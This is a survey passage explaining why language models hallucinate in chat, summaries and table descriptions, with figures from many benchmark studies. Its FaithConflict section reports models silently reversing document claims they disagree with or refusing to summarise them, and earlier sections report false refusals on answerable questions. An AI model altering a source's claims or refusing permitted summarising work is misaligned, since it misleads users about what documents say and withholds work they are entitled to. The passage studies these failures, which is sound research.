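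In *K-FinHallu*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of mistake in Korean conversations about finance, which they call false acceptance (answering without evidence) and false refusal (declining although the evidence is there). GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each replied to the same 404 questions, given the preceding conversation and a set of passages.

| Type of error | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
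|---|---|---|
| False refusal | 186 | 3 |
| False acceptance | 14 | 44 |
| Contradictory, unverifiable or irrelevant answer | 14 | 21 |

The two models failed in nearly opposite ways, so a single hallucination rate would hide the difference that matters most to a bank choosing between them. The rate would also depend on whether false refusals count. Cho and colleagues count them as hallucinations, but a false refusal is closer to a failure to help, because it adds no facts about the subject. It is still wrong about the documents if it states that they don't contain the answer.

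The same study includes figures from a deployed financial chatbot. Human assessors flagged 960 of its 2,265 replies as errors. Experts inspected 434 of these and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. If the inspected replies were typical of the flagged ones, about 22% of all the chatbot's replies contained a hallucination. Of the 224, 82 contained material the passages did not support, and another 65 answered a question for which the passages held no evidence. Only 11 were false refusals, and another 11 were inconsistent with something said earlier in the conversation.

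Automatic checkers also often misclassify refusals. Cho and colleagues had 12 general-purpose models sort replies into faithful answers, hallucinations, false refusals and justified refusals. GPT-5 was the most accurate overall, at 85.5%, but it sorted only 62.5% of the refusals correctly, and no model exceeded 68.3%. The commercial models tended to treat even justified refusals as faults. Using such a checker to improve a chatbot could make it less likely to say that it has no evidence.

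### When the question has several meanings

The documents may contain several answers to "How much is a room?" If a single room costs £90 in winter and a double costs £160 in summer, the answer "Rooms cost £90" uses a real figure from the source but omits that it applies only to single rooms in winter.

Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that the reply should instead depend on the number of possible meanings. If there are two or three, the system should give a short answer for each. If there are about four to eight, it should list the options without explaining them, and if there are more, it should ask what the user has in mind. In every case, it should end by asking for more information.

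All 13 models did badly on these questions. They tended to pick a plausible meaning and answer it, despite instructions to say when they needed clarification. Some of the test questions may have been unusually abrupt, because the researchers had added them to the end of existing conversations. In a natural conversation, earlier turns might have narrowed the meaning. Still, models that have learned to decline unanswerable questions do not necessarily recognise ambiguous ones. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3 did comparatively well on unanswerable questions but poorly on ambiguous ones.

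The difference may be that an unanswerable question leaves the model without evidence, while an ambiguous one often comes with passages that closely fit the assumed meaning. A checker could easily pass "Rooms cost £90" after comparing it with a passage about winter prices for single rooms. The user would then discover the missing conditions only when trying to book.

### When an earlier answer was wrong

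Suppose a chatbot says that the Harbour Hotel opened in 2010, although the passage it was given has the correct year, 2012. The mistake stays in the conversation, which the model reads before each new reply, but the passage may be dropped. Some systems keep only the passages fetched for the latest message. If that message is about parking, those passages may not mention when the hotel opened, so the model sees only the wrong year.

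This also complicates the definition of faithfulness. Katsis and colleagues count an answer as faithful if it agrees with the passages or with earlier turns, and Cho and colleagues also treat the conversation as part of the source. This is reasonable, since the user may have supplied facts that the documents lack. But by the same rule, a chatbot that repeats "2010" is agreeing with part of its source. Cho and colleagues avoid this problem by placing only one error in each test conversation and keeping the turns before it correct. They acknowledge that they therefore cannot study how errors build up.

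A user can interrupt the process by objecting. In the conversations that Rosenthal and colleagues collected, 15% of the tasks end with the user objecting to the last answer or asking for clarification. Models did worse on these than on ordinary follow-up questions, and the researchers suggest that current models are better at continuing a conversation than at correcting themselves.

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) looked at how errors change from turn to turn. They wrote 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The model under test received no documents but had to cite a source for each factual claim, and some versions could search the web. For all subjects except programming, an automatic judge looked up a sample of the citations,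 read the full text where possible, and counted a claim as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or the text did not fully support the claim.

Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average hallucination rate, at 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without search. GPT-5.2 Thinking had a rate of 38.2% with search and 53.8% without. These models date from late 2025, and current ones probably have lower rates. For example, GPT-5.2 without thinking had a rate of 58.8%, compared with 71.8% for the earlier GPT-5.

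In law, research and medicine, hallucination rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes. As evidence, they measured the share of wrong references from the first turn that reappeared later in conversations about research. It ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek Reasoner to 20.5% for GPT-5.2. Most wrong references therefore did not return, but this measure would miss any error that a model carried forward without citing the same source again.

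The follow-up questions may also have contributed. The model playing the user had instructions to be specific, and the study also found that models often guess when asked about obscure facts. In programming, where the rate fell over the conversation, the researchers noticed that the task usually narrowed from building something to fixing one part of it, which left less room for invention. Narrower questions may therefore make programming answers easier to get right and scholarly answers harder. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the follow-up questions fixed and correcting the first answer in half the conversations.

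### Real sources that do not support the claim

A wrong citation is fairly easy to catch, because the paper or court case does not exist or its details don't match. It takes longer to notice that a real source doesn't support the claim it is cited for. In one example from Fan and colleagues, a model correctly cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of factual test questions, but said the questions covered time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

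The table gives the two failure rates for questions about research. The columns overlap because a claim with a wrong reference usually also lacks support.

| Model | Wrong reference | Claim not supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Subtracting the rate of wrong references from each model's total hallucination rate on these questions gives the share of claims that cited a real source that didn't support them. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, this share was about 47% without search and 46% with it. Search removed most of the false references but barely reduced unsupported claims attributed to real sources. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share fell from about 45% without search to 23% with it.

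Fan and colleagues offer two reasons for the remaining errors. First, many papers were available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results, so the models may have described papers without reading the details. Second, Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, while GPT more often cited research papers. The automatic judge is also less reliable on support. It agreed with human annotators on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of judgements about support, although the two humans agreed with each other only 92.5% of the time.

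A chatbot that answers from a company's own documents rarely needs to invent a reference, because the system has a record of which passages it retrieved. But it can still cite a passage that doesn't support its claim. If it puts a link to the Harbour Hotel's page beside "WiFi is free", the claim looks checked, and only users who follow the link will discover that the page doesn't mention WiFi.

### What one-shot tasks avoid

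Two of these failures do not really arise when a model summarises an article or describes a record in one go. The user has already supplied the source, so a vague follow-up question cannot send a search to the wrong passages. There is also no earlier answer to repeat, although a model writing a long summary can build on a mistake in its opening paragraph. Even when a model writes a podcast script for two speakers from documents, there is no user whose next question could change the search.

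Information can also be missing in one-shot tasks, as with the blank WiFi field in the Harbour Hotel's record, but a description can leave WiFi out and readers may not notice. A chatbot that has just been asked about WiFi can't leave it out without ignoring the question. It has to reply that it doesn't know, which is the reply many models are worst at producing.

Ambiguity is a weaker parallel. The instruction "Summarise this report" doesn't specify which parts matter, so a model may choose the wrong ones. The summary is then less useful, but every sentence in it can still come from the report. If the user replies, "What about the costs?", the model has to work out which costs the user means and whether the report includes them at all.

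## Why do summaries say things the article does not?

A model that summarises an article is given the whole text but can't simply repeat it. To reduce 400 words to 25, it has to select the important facts, merge details from different sentences and put them in more general terms, and it can make mistakes at each step. *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) found the following errors in language models' summaries of interviews and city council meetings.

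| Error | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped entity | The fleet due to replace the current one is over budget | The current fleet is over budget |
| Faulty merging | Three carmakers plan to cut 30,000, 30,000 and 40,000 jobs | They plan to cut 300,000 jobs in total |
| Lost attribution | In one man's opinion, airlines have forfeited the right to regulate themselves | Airlines have forfeited that right |
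| Lost qualification | A ruling could allow students who failed to graduate | A judge "has allowed" them to "potentially graduate" |
| Added background | No mention of President Obama calling for procurement reform | President Obama has called for procurement reform |

Programs that build a summary by copying whole sentences from the article avoid most of these errors. Researchers wanted systems that could write their own sentences, but systems trained on one of the main datasets they built for this purpose also learned to add facts that weren't in the article.

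### Reference summaries that went beyond the article

*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles. Each article opened with a journalist's one-sentence introduction, which the researchers removed and used as the reference summary of the rest. About 36% of the words in these summaries don't appear in the remaining article, compared with 17% in similar datasets from CNN and the Daily Mail.

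A summary can use a word that is missing from the article and still be supported by it. In one example, the summary places a plane accident in Portugal, which a reader could infer because the article puts the beach south-west of Lisbon. But when an article's opening sentence is removed to serve as the summary, facts can be lost with it, because journalists have little reason to repeat what they have just written. The article about the accident now begins by referring to "the incident", without the sentence that described it.

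Maynez and colleagues measured the effect two years later. They took 500 XSum articles, each with one-sentence summaries by the journalist and by four systems trained on the dataset. Three annotators marked unsupported words in all 2,500 summaries. The table gives the percentage of summaries in which all three marked the same word. In this study, "intrinsic" means misusing terms from the article.

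| Writer | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| PtGen, which can copy words from the article | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| TConvS2S, Narayan and colleagues' system | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| TranS2S, without pretraining | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| BertS2S, pretrained on general text | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |

The systems added outside material about as often as the journalists did, as one would expect from training on the journalists' sentences. But of the systems' summaries with additions, only about 3% (PtGen) to 10% (BertS2S) were true. Maynez and colleagues presumed, without checking, that the journalists' summaries were factual.

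These low percentages are for whole summaries. A summary counted as true only if all three annotators accepted everything in it, so one that added a correct year and an invented name would have counted as false. The proportion of individual additions that were true was therefore probably higher.

The systems misused the article's own terms more than twice as often as the journalists did, so these intrinsic errors are harder to attribute to the training data. PtGen produced the fewest summaries with added information but the most with intrinsic errors, so copying the right words evidently does not ensure that a system connects them correctly.

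Models that write summaries from a prompt do not need such reference texts. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to look for unsupported words in summaries by four small models. It found them in 25% of Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of XSum articles, far below the 73% for the best system in 2020. The comparison is rough because people checked the earlier summaries. A much smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, was still unfaithful in 70% of its summaries of XSum articles, so avoiding XSum's reference texts is not enough to keep summaries faithful.

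### When the source is a conversation

Llama 3.1 8B wrote unfaithful summaries for 17% of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 30% of short chats. Larger models show the same difference. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) asked two linguists to check summaries of everyday conversations and found inconsistencies in about 23% of those by GPT-4. They contrast this with an earlier study in which fewer than 5% of GPT-3's news summaries contained errors.

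One reason is that people leave out what they both know. In one of the chats, Greg tells Betsy that he has to work late, and they argue about who will collect Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary called Johnny "their son". This is a sensible guess, but neither of them says how Johnny is related to them, so he could be a stepson or a nephew.

Ferracane and colleagues use the term "circumstantial inference" for a conclusion that the conversation suggests but does not directly support. Such inferences made up about 38% of the errors by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, an early open model. They made up only 1% of the errors by BART, an older model trained specifically for summarisation, which made more basic mistakes of logic.

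These cases test the rule that anything a reader could infer from the source is not a hallucination. Ferracane and colleagues argue that guessing at family ties may be reasonable in a summary of casual talk. Inferring diabetes from a doctor and patient's discussion of blood sugar would be more serious, because the medical record could then include a diagnosis the doctor never made. How much inference to allow therefore depends on what people will do with the summary.

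Models also confuse the speakers. In a chat that Huang and colleagues reproduce, Pam asks Robert to collect some balloons and he asks her to text him the shop's address. In one model's summary, Robert provides the address. Ferracane and colleagues examined errors about who or what a statement referred to. They found that 58% of the language models' errors of this kind credited something to the wrong source, compared with 5% of BART's.

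A more recent study, *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), used a stricter test. Annotators checked 192 summaries of conversations between people and an AI assistant, all written by Llama 3.3 70B, and found at least one hallucination in 70.3%. They also looked for turns in the wrong order and small changes of meaning, so the result doesn't mean that the model is three times worse than GPT-4. Each type of error usually affected only one or two sentences.

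Ramnath and colleagues also looked for what they call viewpoint distortion, in which the summary states as fact something a speaker said. Suppose a guest writes to a booking site, "The Harbour Hotel charged me twice." The source supports the summary "The guest said the hotel had charged them twice", but not "The hotel charged the guest twice", because the guest may have misread the bill. This error appeared in 20.8% of the summaries. They left it out of the hallucination total because it does little harm in casual conversations, although they consider it a problem when a customer is talking to a bank.

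Viewpoint distortion was most common at the start of summaries. Users often began by explaining why they needed help, and the model repeated the explanation as fact. Additions were most common at the end, where the model tended to include a comment of its own.

### How leaving words out changes a claim

A summary has to omit details, but omitting a detail that limits a claim makes the claim broader than the article's. One medical abstract reported that weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "effective and safe" for this group. The model dropped the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and added a safety claim that was not in the abstract's conclusion.

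The example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), who compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They classed a conclusion as broad if it did any of the following:

- described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- reported a result in the present tense
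- recommended an action

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. When the models were asked simply to summarise them, ChatGPT-4o drew broad conclusions in 65 summaries, Llama 3.3 70B in 89 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 40. Across the whole set of abstracts, though, the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in those written by experts for a medical digest.

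These figures include some harmless changes. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts as broadening the claim, though many readers would see it as ordinary summary style. Leaving out a dose or a time limit matters more.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training on human ratings may favour confident, widely applicable answers, but they did not test this. Instructing the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved, from 31 broad conclusions in the medical abstracts to 24.

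Unsupported claims remain common in medical summaries. *Faithful by Design* (2026) rated 51 pairs of clinical trials and model-written summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Summaries scored lowest on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55, and next lowest on the accuracy of facts and figures, at 2.29. Summaries for patients did slightly worse on unsupported claims than those for other readers, perhaps because plain language requires more rewording. A single annotator did all the scoring, so small differences between groups of readers are uncertain.

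### Long sources and missing topics

More source text does not always lead to more unsupported content. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) gave five models between two and ten documents and asked for a list of points about one topic. As the number of documents grew, the error rate changed by no more than about five percentage points for most models. The models included a smaller share of the relevant points, so the main effect of extra documents was omission.

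The error rates were high, at 20–45% of the points for news and 52–75% for conversations. But Belem and colleagues counted as an error any point that did not match their list of relevant points. They inspected more than 700 points by hand and found that most errors were off-topic, repetitive or too general. Such points can still agree with the source, so these rates are not comparable with the others in this section.

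Errors were more frequent towards the end of the summaries, as were the additions in DIAL-SUMMER. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) examines the same pattern in summaries of long documents such as scientific papers and government reports. These studies do not establish the cause, but a model may use the most prominent material first and have less to draw on later.

Having too little to report is a problem when the user asks about a topic the source doesn't cover. Belem and colleagues told models to reply "No insights found" in such cases, but GPT-4o still wrote a summary about 44% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 79%. Chatbots have similar trouble with unanswerable questions.

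Models make similar errors when asked to summarise a topic that the source mentions only briefly. Tang and colleagues asked five models from 2023 for summaries of particular topics in 100 transcripts. On average, 37% of interview summaries about a main topic contained an unsupported sentence, compared with 46% for a marginal topic. For council meetings, the figures were 30% and 44%. When the topic was marginal, most of the models added information from outside the transcript. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had the lowest error rates, more often wrote about something else in the transcript or, occasionally, stated that the topic did not come up.

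### When the model disagrees with the source

A model may also change a claim that conflicts with its training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied this with FaithConflict, a dataset of 940 document pairs. The documents in each pair differ in only one claim, which each presents as the conclusion of a large study. The confirming version agrees with what models have learned, for example that babies should sleep on their backs, while the opposing version conflicts with it, for example by recommending that babies sleep on their stomachs.

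The pairs cover three kinds of subject. There are 386 about dangerous or prejudiced claims, 248 about harmless facts and mathematics, and 306 about contested questions on which a model should have no firm view. The documents average 264 words, and each model had to summarise them in one sentence. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if the model added a separate note of disagreement. The main measure, called FaithGap, is a subtraction:

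FaithGap = % of confirming documents summarised faithfully − % of opposing documents summarised faithfully

A gap of zero means that the model is equally faithful whether or not it agrees with the document. Poor summarising ability cannot explain the gap, because the models summarised the confirming versions almost perfectly. An LLM judge classified the summaries, and in a sample of 100, its judgements of faithfulness all matched the majority of five human annotators.

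When asked directly for a summary, all 22 model versions were faithful to a larger share of the confirming documents than of the opposing ones, with gaps of 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap; it was faithful to 99.0% of the confirming documents but only 66.7% of the opposing ones. Larger models tended to have larger gaps. Llama 3.1's rose from 7.2 points for the 8B version to 26.1 for the 70B version, and to 40.7 when the larger model had to reason step by step first. On contested questions, the gap was close to zero.

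The gap grew most during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. Zahraei and colleagues could compare the stages of training because some developers release intermediate versions of their models.

| Model | Gap before preference training | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
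| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |

They propose that the training pairs mark faithful summaries of objectionable claims as the worse answers. When they rebuilt the pairs to rank faithful summaries as better, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Removing safety-related examples only reduced the gap from 21.8 to 20.2. It made the model more faithful to documents with dangerous or prejudiced claims, but slightly less faithful to those about harmless facts. Safety training therefore seems to explain only part of the gap, and parametric knowledge probably explains much of the rest.

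The gap also combines silent reversals with refusals. On the dangerous and prejudiced claims, Tulu 3 70B reversed the claim without comment in 46.9% of its summaries after preference training, up from 6.2% before. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed only 1.3% and refused to summarise 46.6%. A refusal is unhelpful, but the reader can see that something is missing, whereas a silent reversal misleads the reader about what the document claims.

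Some of the summaries that Zahraei and colleagues count as unfaithful may be good ones, because they instructed their judge to treat phrases such as "according to the document" as weakening the claim. Ramnath and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and fault summaries that repeat a speaker's claim without attributing it. Attributing every claim would lower both of a model's percentages without changing the gap. The gap would be larger for a model that attributes mainly doubtful claims, but a careful human writer might do the same.

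Silent reversals may also be rarer outside the experiment. Zahraei and colleagues tested seven models on 328 real posts containing health misinformation. With a direct request, the models were unfaithful to 37–46% of the posts, mostly by softening the claim. Across all 4,592 responses, including those with step-by-step reasoning, only two reversed the claim. They think reversals were rare because informal posts make their claims less forcefully than the official-sounding documents in FaithConflict.

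Zahraei and colleagues distinguish this problem, in which the model suppresses or alters source content, from hallucination, which they define as inventing content that the source lacks. The distinction works for a refusal, which adds no claim about the subject, but it is less convincing for a reversal. If a leaflet recommends that babies sleep on their stomachs and the summary changes this to their backs, the summary contradicts its source, which makes it an intrinsic hallucination under the 2022 definition.

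The advice in that summary is correct, but a health official using the summary to screen for dangerous leaflets would wrongly pass this one. Checking the advice against medical knowledge would not reveal the error, because only the leaflet shows what it recommended. Standard summarisation tests, such as FaithBench, are also likely to miss it, since they use mostly uncontroversial sources that contain little that a model would correct.

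## Why do models misreport tables and records?

A model summarising an article can reuse much of its wording, but a model describing a table has to decide which values matter, work out what they mean and write every sentence itself. *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) points out that older systems chose the facts and worded them in separate steps, while a neural network trained end to end blurs the two. This makes its errors harder to trace, but most still belong to a recognisable step.

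### From values to sentences

Suppose the Harbour Hotel also recorded 610 guests in June, 840 in July and 790 in August. A model describing the hotel's summer has to choose which facts to report. In early tests for *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) found that models commonly mentioned identifiers, timestamps and other details that readers don't need. These details are faithful to the data, but a model hallucinates when it chooses an empty field and reports a value for it.

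The model also has to put the facts in order and attach each value to the right person, place or date. "The hotel had 840 guests in August" is wrong if 840 is the figure for another month. This mistake is easy to make in sports reports because both teams have the same kinds of statistics. One of Wiseman and colleagues' systems gave the Utah Jazz and the Houston Rockets the same record of 38 wins and 26 losses, then wrote that the Rockets had out-rebounded the Rockets.

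Some statements require calculating or comparing figures in the record. For example, the hotel's summer total of 2,240 guests is not in the record, and "guest numbers rose all summer" is wrong because they fell in August. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (Wang, 2020) quotes a computer-written report in which the Rockets trail the Denver Nuggets by eight points at half-time and then outscore them 59–42. That would be a nine-point win, but the table shows that the Rockets won by 12.

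Finally, the wording can change what a value means. "840 guests a day" has the right number but the wrong period. Kasner and Dušek noticed that models guess the unit when the data don't give one, for example whether a wind speed is in metres per second or kilometres per hour. In one of their forecasts, a model wrote that rain would last three hours, apparently because the data gave rainfall for three-hour periods. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (2020) mentions restaurant records in which "family-friendly=no" became "adult-only", although a restaurant that doesn't suit families may still admit children.

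Wording can also add a cause that isn't in the data. "Guest numbers fell in August because of the weather" reads well, but the record shows only that they fell. The report on the Jazz and the Rockets has the same error, since it attributes a victory to rebounds. A journalist who watched the game might know why a team won, but the reason can't be found in a table of statistics.

### How a blank field becomes "no WiFi"

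The Harbour Hotel's record has the label "WiFi" with nothing after it. A language model writes by predicting likely words, and hotel descriptions usually mention either "free WiFi" or "no WiFi" and rarely say that the information is missing. A hotel with WiFi would probably have filled in the field, so the blank makes "no WiFi" the likelier phrase. This explanation is plausible but untested. Kasner and Dušek did not count filled blanks separately from other additions, so their study doesn't show how often models fill them.

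*How (Not) to Find Errors in LLM Outputs* (Dušek, 2026) gives a similar case from a 2018 competition on restaurant descriptions. The record contained a name (Cotto), a type (coffee shop) and a nearby place. One system wrote that Cotto had "a low price range", and another called it a pub. Overall quality scores can hide invented facts like these. The description with the invented price scored 85 out of 100, the same as one that had no added facts but called Cotto only "a place".

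Cotto's record had no price field, not even an empty one. Deleting blank fields before the model sees the data would remove a misleading cue, but the model could still mention WiFi because hotel descriptions usually do.

### Reference texts that didn't match the data

Older systems learned, partly from their training texts, to fill gaps. Wiseman and colleagues built RotoWire, a dataset of about 4,900 basketball reports paired with tables of statistics. On average, each game has 628 table values and a 337-word report. Journalists wrote the reports for players of fantasy basketball, a game scored on real players' statistics, so the reports should have stayed close to the numbers.

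Wang found that only about 60% of the reports' content could be traced to the tables. In a sample of 30 reports, Wang categorised 157 statements that had no direct match in the data.

| Type of statement | Share |
|---|---|
| Earlier results, career records and averages | 43.9% |
| The teams' schedules | 21.0% |
| Moments during the game, such as a late winning shot | 14.7% |
| Judgements, such as a player having carried the team | 14.7% |
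| Combined statistics for several players | 5.7% |

A reader could work out the combined statistics from the table, so they are not hallucinations by the usual definition. Most of the rest came from the journalists' wider knowledge. A model trained on these reports learns that they often mention a team's recent form, but the table doesn't include that information.

Wiseman and colleagues measured accuracy with a program that extracted facts from each report and looked them up in the tables. About 72% of the facts from their best neural system were correct, compared with 99% for a simple template with slots for names and numbers. But the template also ended every report with the same invented fixtures, a home game against the Dallas Mavericks for one team and a trip to play the Bulls for the other. The program missed these errors because the tables had no schedule.

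Wang then removed the unsupported content from the reports, which shortened them by more than a third. Training on the trimmed reports reduced the share of wrong facts from 25.2% to 20.1% for one system and from 12.5% to 8.5% for a better one. Divergence was therefore only part of the problem, since the systems still had to find the right values among hundreds of similar ones.

WikiBio is much larger than RotoWire, with about 728,000 pairs, but its texts are single sentences averaging 26 words. Most of these sentences contain information missing from the fact boxes beside them, partly because Wikipedia's editors didn't write the sentences to describe the boxes.

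The restaurant competition used the E2E dataset, whose records have only a few fields, such as price range and customer rating. Its reference texts sometimes added facts that were not in the records, but they also left facts out. Dušek, Novikova and Rieser report in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) that the competing systems omitted facts more often than they added them. Systems that added fewer facts also tended to omit more.

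Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser tested the effect of these mismatches in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (2019). They trained the TGen system on the original data and again on a cleaned version, then counted its errors on the original test records, averaging over several runs.

| Training data | Facts omitted | Facts added | Wrong values | Fully correct texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
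| Original | 178.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 496.4 |
| Cleaned | 0.8 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 624.8 |

Cleaning removed about 97% of the errors, but nearly all of the improvement was in omissions. Additions were rare to begin with and fell by less than a third. The experiment is strong evidence that models copy patterns in their reference texts, but weaker evidence that cleaning stops hallucination. Cleaning also worked far better than Wang's trimming, probably because a restaurant record has only a handful of fields, while a basketball game has hundreds of values.

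Parikh and colleagues tried to prevent the mismatch when they built ToTTo, a dataset released in 2020. It pairs Wikipedia tables with sentences from the same pages. Annotators highlighted the cells that supported a sentence, deleted anything the table did not support, and edited the rest so that it made sense on its own. Given the sentence "The Harbour Hotel, near the station, has 40 rooms", an annotator would highlight the cell containing 40 and delete "near the station".

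A model trained on ToTTo receives a table with certain cells highlighted and has to describe only those. It doesn't have to choose which facts to include, and this training does far less to encourage it to add others. It can still attach a value to the wrong row, miscalculate or choose a misleading word. The highlighting also makes the task easier than most real ones, since someone who wants a forecast from a file of weather measurements is unlikely to mark the important numbers first.

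### Testing models on new data without reference texts

Models that follow instructions can describe a table without training on paired examples, so Kasner and Dušek used no reference texts. They also avoided existing test sets, which the models might have seen in training. Instead, they used their tool, Quintd, to download new data from public sources between November 2023 and January 2024. They collected 100 test records for each of five tasks: weather forecasts, phone descriptions, ice hockey reports, captions for health charts, and short descriptions of people, companies, countries and films.

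Kasner and Dušek tested three open models with about 7 billion parameters each (Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr), plus GPT-3.5 for comparison. They asked each model to write one paragraph using only facts it could derive from the data. Before prompting the models, they removed irrelevant fields, added missing units and thinned out the longest weather and health records. These steps should have made the task easier, so the models might have done worse with the raw files.

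One hundred crowdworkers each checked 20 texts against charts or tables of the data, marking the exact words that were wrong. GPT-4 checked the same texts separately. Both used four error categories, which the instructions illustrated with the example of a phone that has a 320x240-pixel display and comes in black, blue and grey.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Contradicts the data | It has a 320x320 display |
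| Not checkable | The data can't confirm it | It is produced in Finland |
| Misleading | Gives a false impression in context | It is available in black |
| Other | Irrelevant, repetitive or badly written | The data seem to be incomplete |

The first two categories correspond to contradictions and additions. A misleading statement is harder to classify, because the phone does come in black but the text suggests that it comes in no other colour.

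The crowdworkers found at least one error in 85.6% of Llama 2's texts, 81.2% of Mistral's and 75.6% of Zephyr's, or about 80% across the three open models. For GPT-3.5, the figure was 60.6%. GPT-4 checked the texts too and found errors in more of them, with rates of 89–94% for the open models and 75.8% for GPT-3.5. These figures include problems of style and relevance, but such problems were too rare to account for much of the total.

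The overall rates are more reliable than the individual markings. When two people checked the same 100 texts, they agreed only weakly on which words were wrong (a correlation of 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed better on the number of errors in each text (0.53) and on the average for each task (0.85).

### Which data caused the most errors

The next table shows the crowdworkers' average counts for the three open models. The input lengths come from *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026), a later study of the same data. A token is a word or part of a word.

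| Task | Input length in tokens | Contradictions per text | Uncheckable claims per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of a person, company, country or film | 122 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Ice hockey report | 335 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Phone description | 1,280 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Weather forecast | 3,294 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| Health chart caption | 3,742 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

Weather forecasts were by far the worst. They were also the longest texts, which left more room for mistakes, but they still had roughly 12 times as many contradictions per word as the short descriptions.

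Input length is only part of the explanation. The phone records were nearly four times as long as the hockey records but led to fewer contradictions. A phone has one screen size, which a model can copy. A hockey game has goals for two teams in three periods, and a forecast has temperatures, winds and rainfall for every few hours over five days. To give the lowest temperature on Friday, a model has to find all of Friday's values and compare them.

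Models can misreport even a short record, such as that of a hockey game in which the home team, Kristall Saratov, lost 1–5 to HC Norilsk. Llama 2 copied the score correctly but named the wrong winner, writing that Saratov had won "with a final score of 1-5" and had led throughout. Mistral first wrote that Saratov had won 1–0 and then that Norilsk had won 3–1.

The short descriptions instead had few contradictions and many additions. Given a brief entry about Driven Brands, an American car-services company, Llama 2 added a founding year, a headquarters and a list of brands. This was probably because the entry had too little information to fill a paragraph and the model's training data covered the company.

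### What stronger models get wrong

The 80% figure describes small models from 2023. Song and colleagues tested newer models, some much larger, on the same data. They mainly studied training small models on texts written by larger ones, but they also prompted several models directly. GPT-5.1 checked the texts for errors, and the table shows its count per text in all four categories.

| Task | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | GPT-4.1 |
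|---|---|---|---|
| Description of a person, company, country or film | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Ice hockey report | 1.38 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Phone description | 1.22 | 0.49 | 1.05 |
| Weather forecast | 6.10 | 2.53 | 0.76 |
| Health chart caption | 2.11 | 0.99 | 0.53 |

An average error count sets only an upper limit on the share of texts that contain an error, so the two can't be compared directly. If GPT-4.1 averaged 0.12 errors per short description, at most 12% of those descriptions contained one. By the same reasoning, at most 37% of its hockey reports and 76% of its forecasts had an error. The true shares are probably lower, because some texts contain several errors.

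The forecasts improved most. In the 2024 study, people counted 2.57 errors per forecast for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 counted 5.02, so GPT-4.1's 0.76 is a large drop even allowing for the change of judge. GPT-4.1 did worst at describing phones, which requires little calculation, perhaps because models are prone to adding praise or remembered details to such descriptions. GPT-3.5, for example, had described one phone as having a "sleek and compact design".

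GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and more recent models may well do better. Dušek confirmed in a 2026 talk that newer models make fewer errors on this kind of task, but results are worse in languages other than English. The talk also covered a 2025 study in which Onderková and colleagues used tables from new Wikipedia pages and still found a fairly high error rate. Dušek attributes the remaining errors partly to training that never rewards correctness directly. Models learn to predict the next word and then to write answers that people rate highly, and a wrong but plausible number can satisfy both aims.

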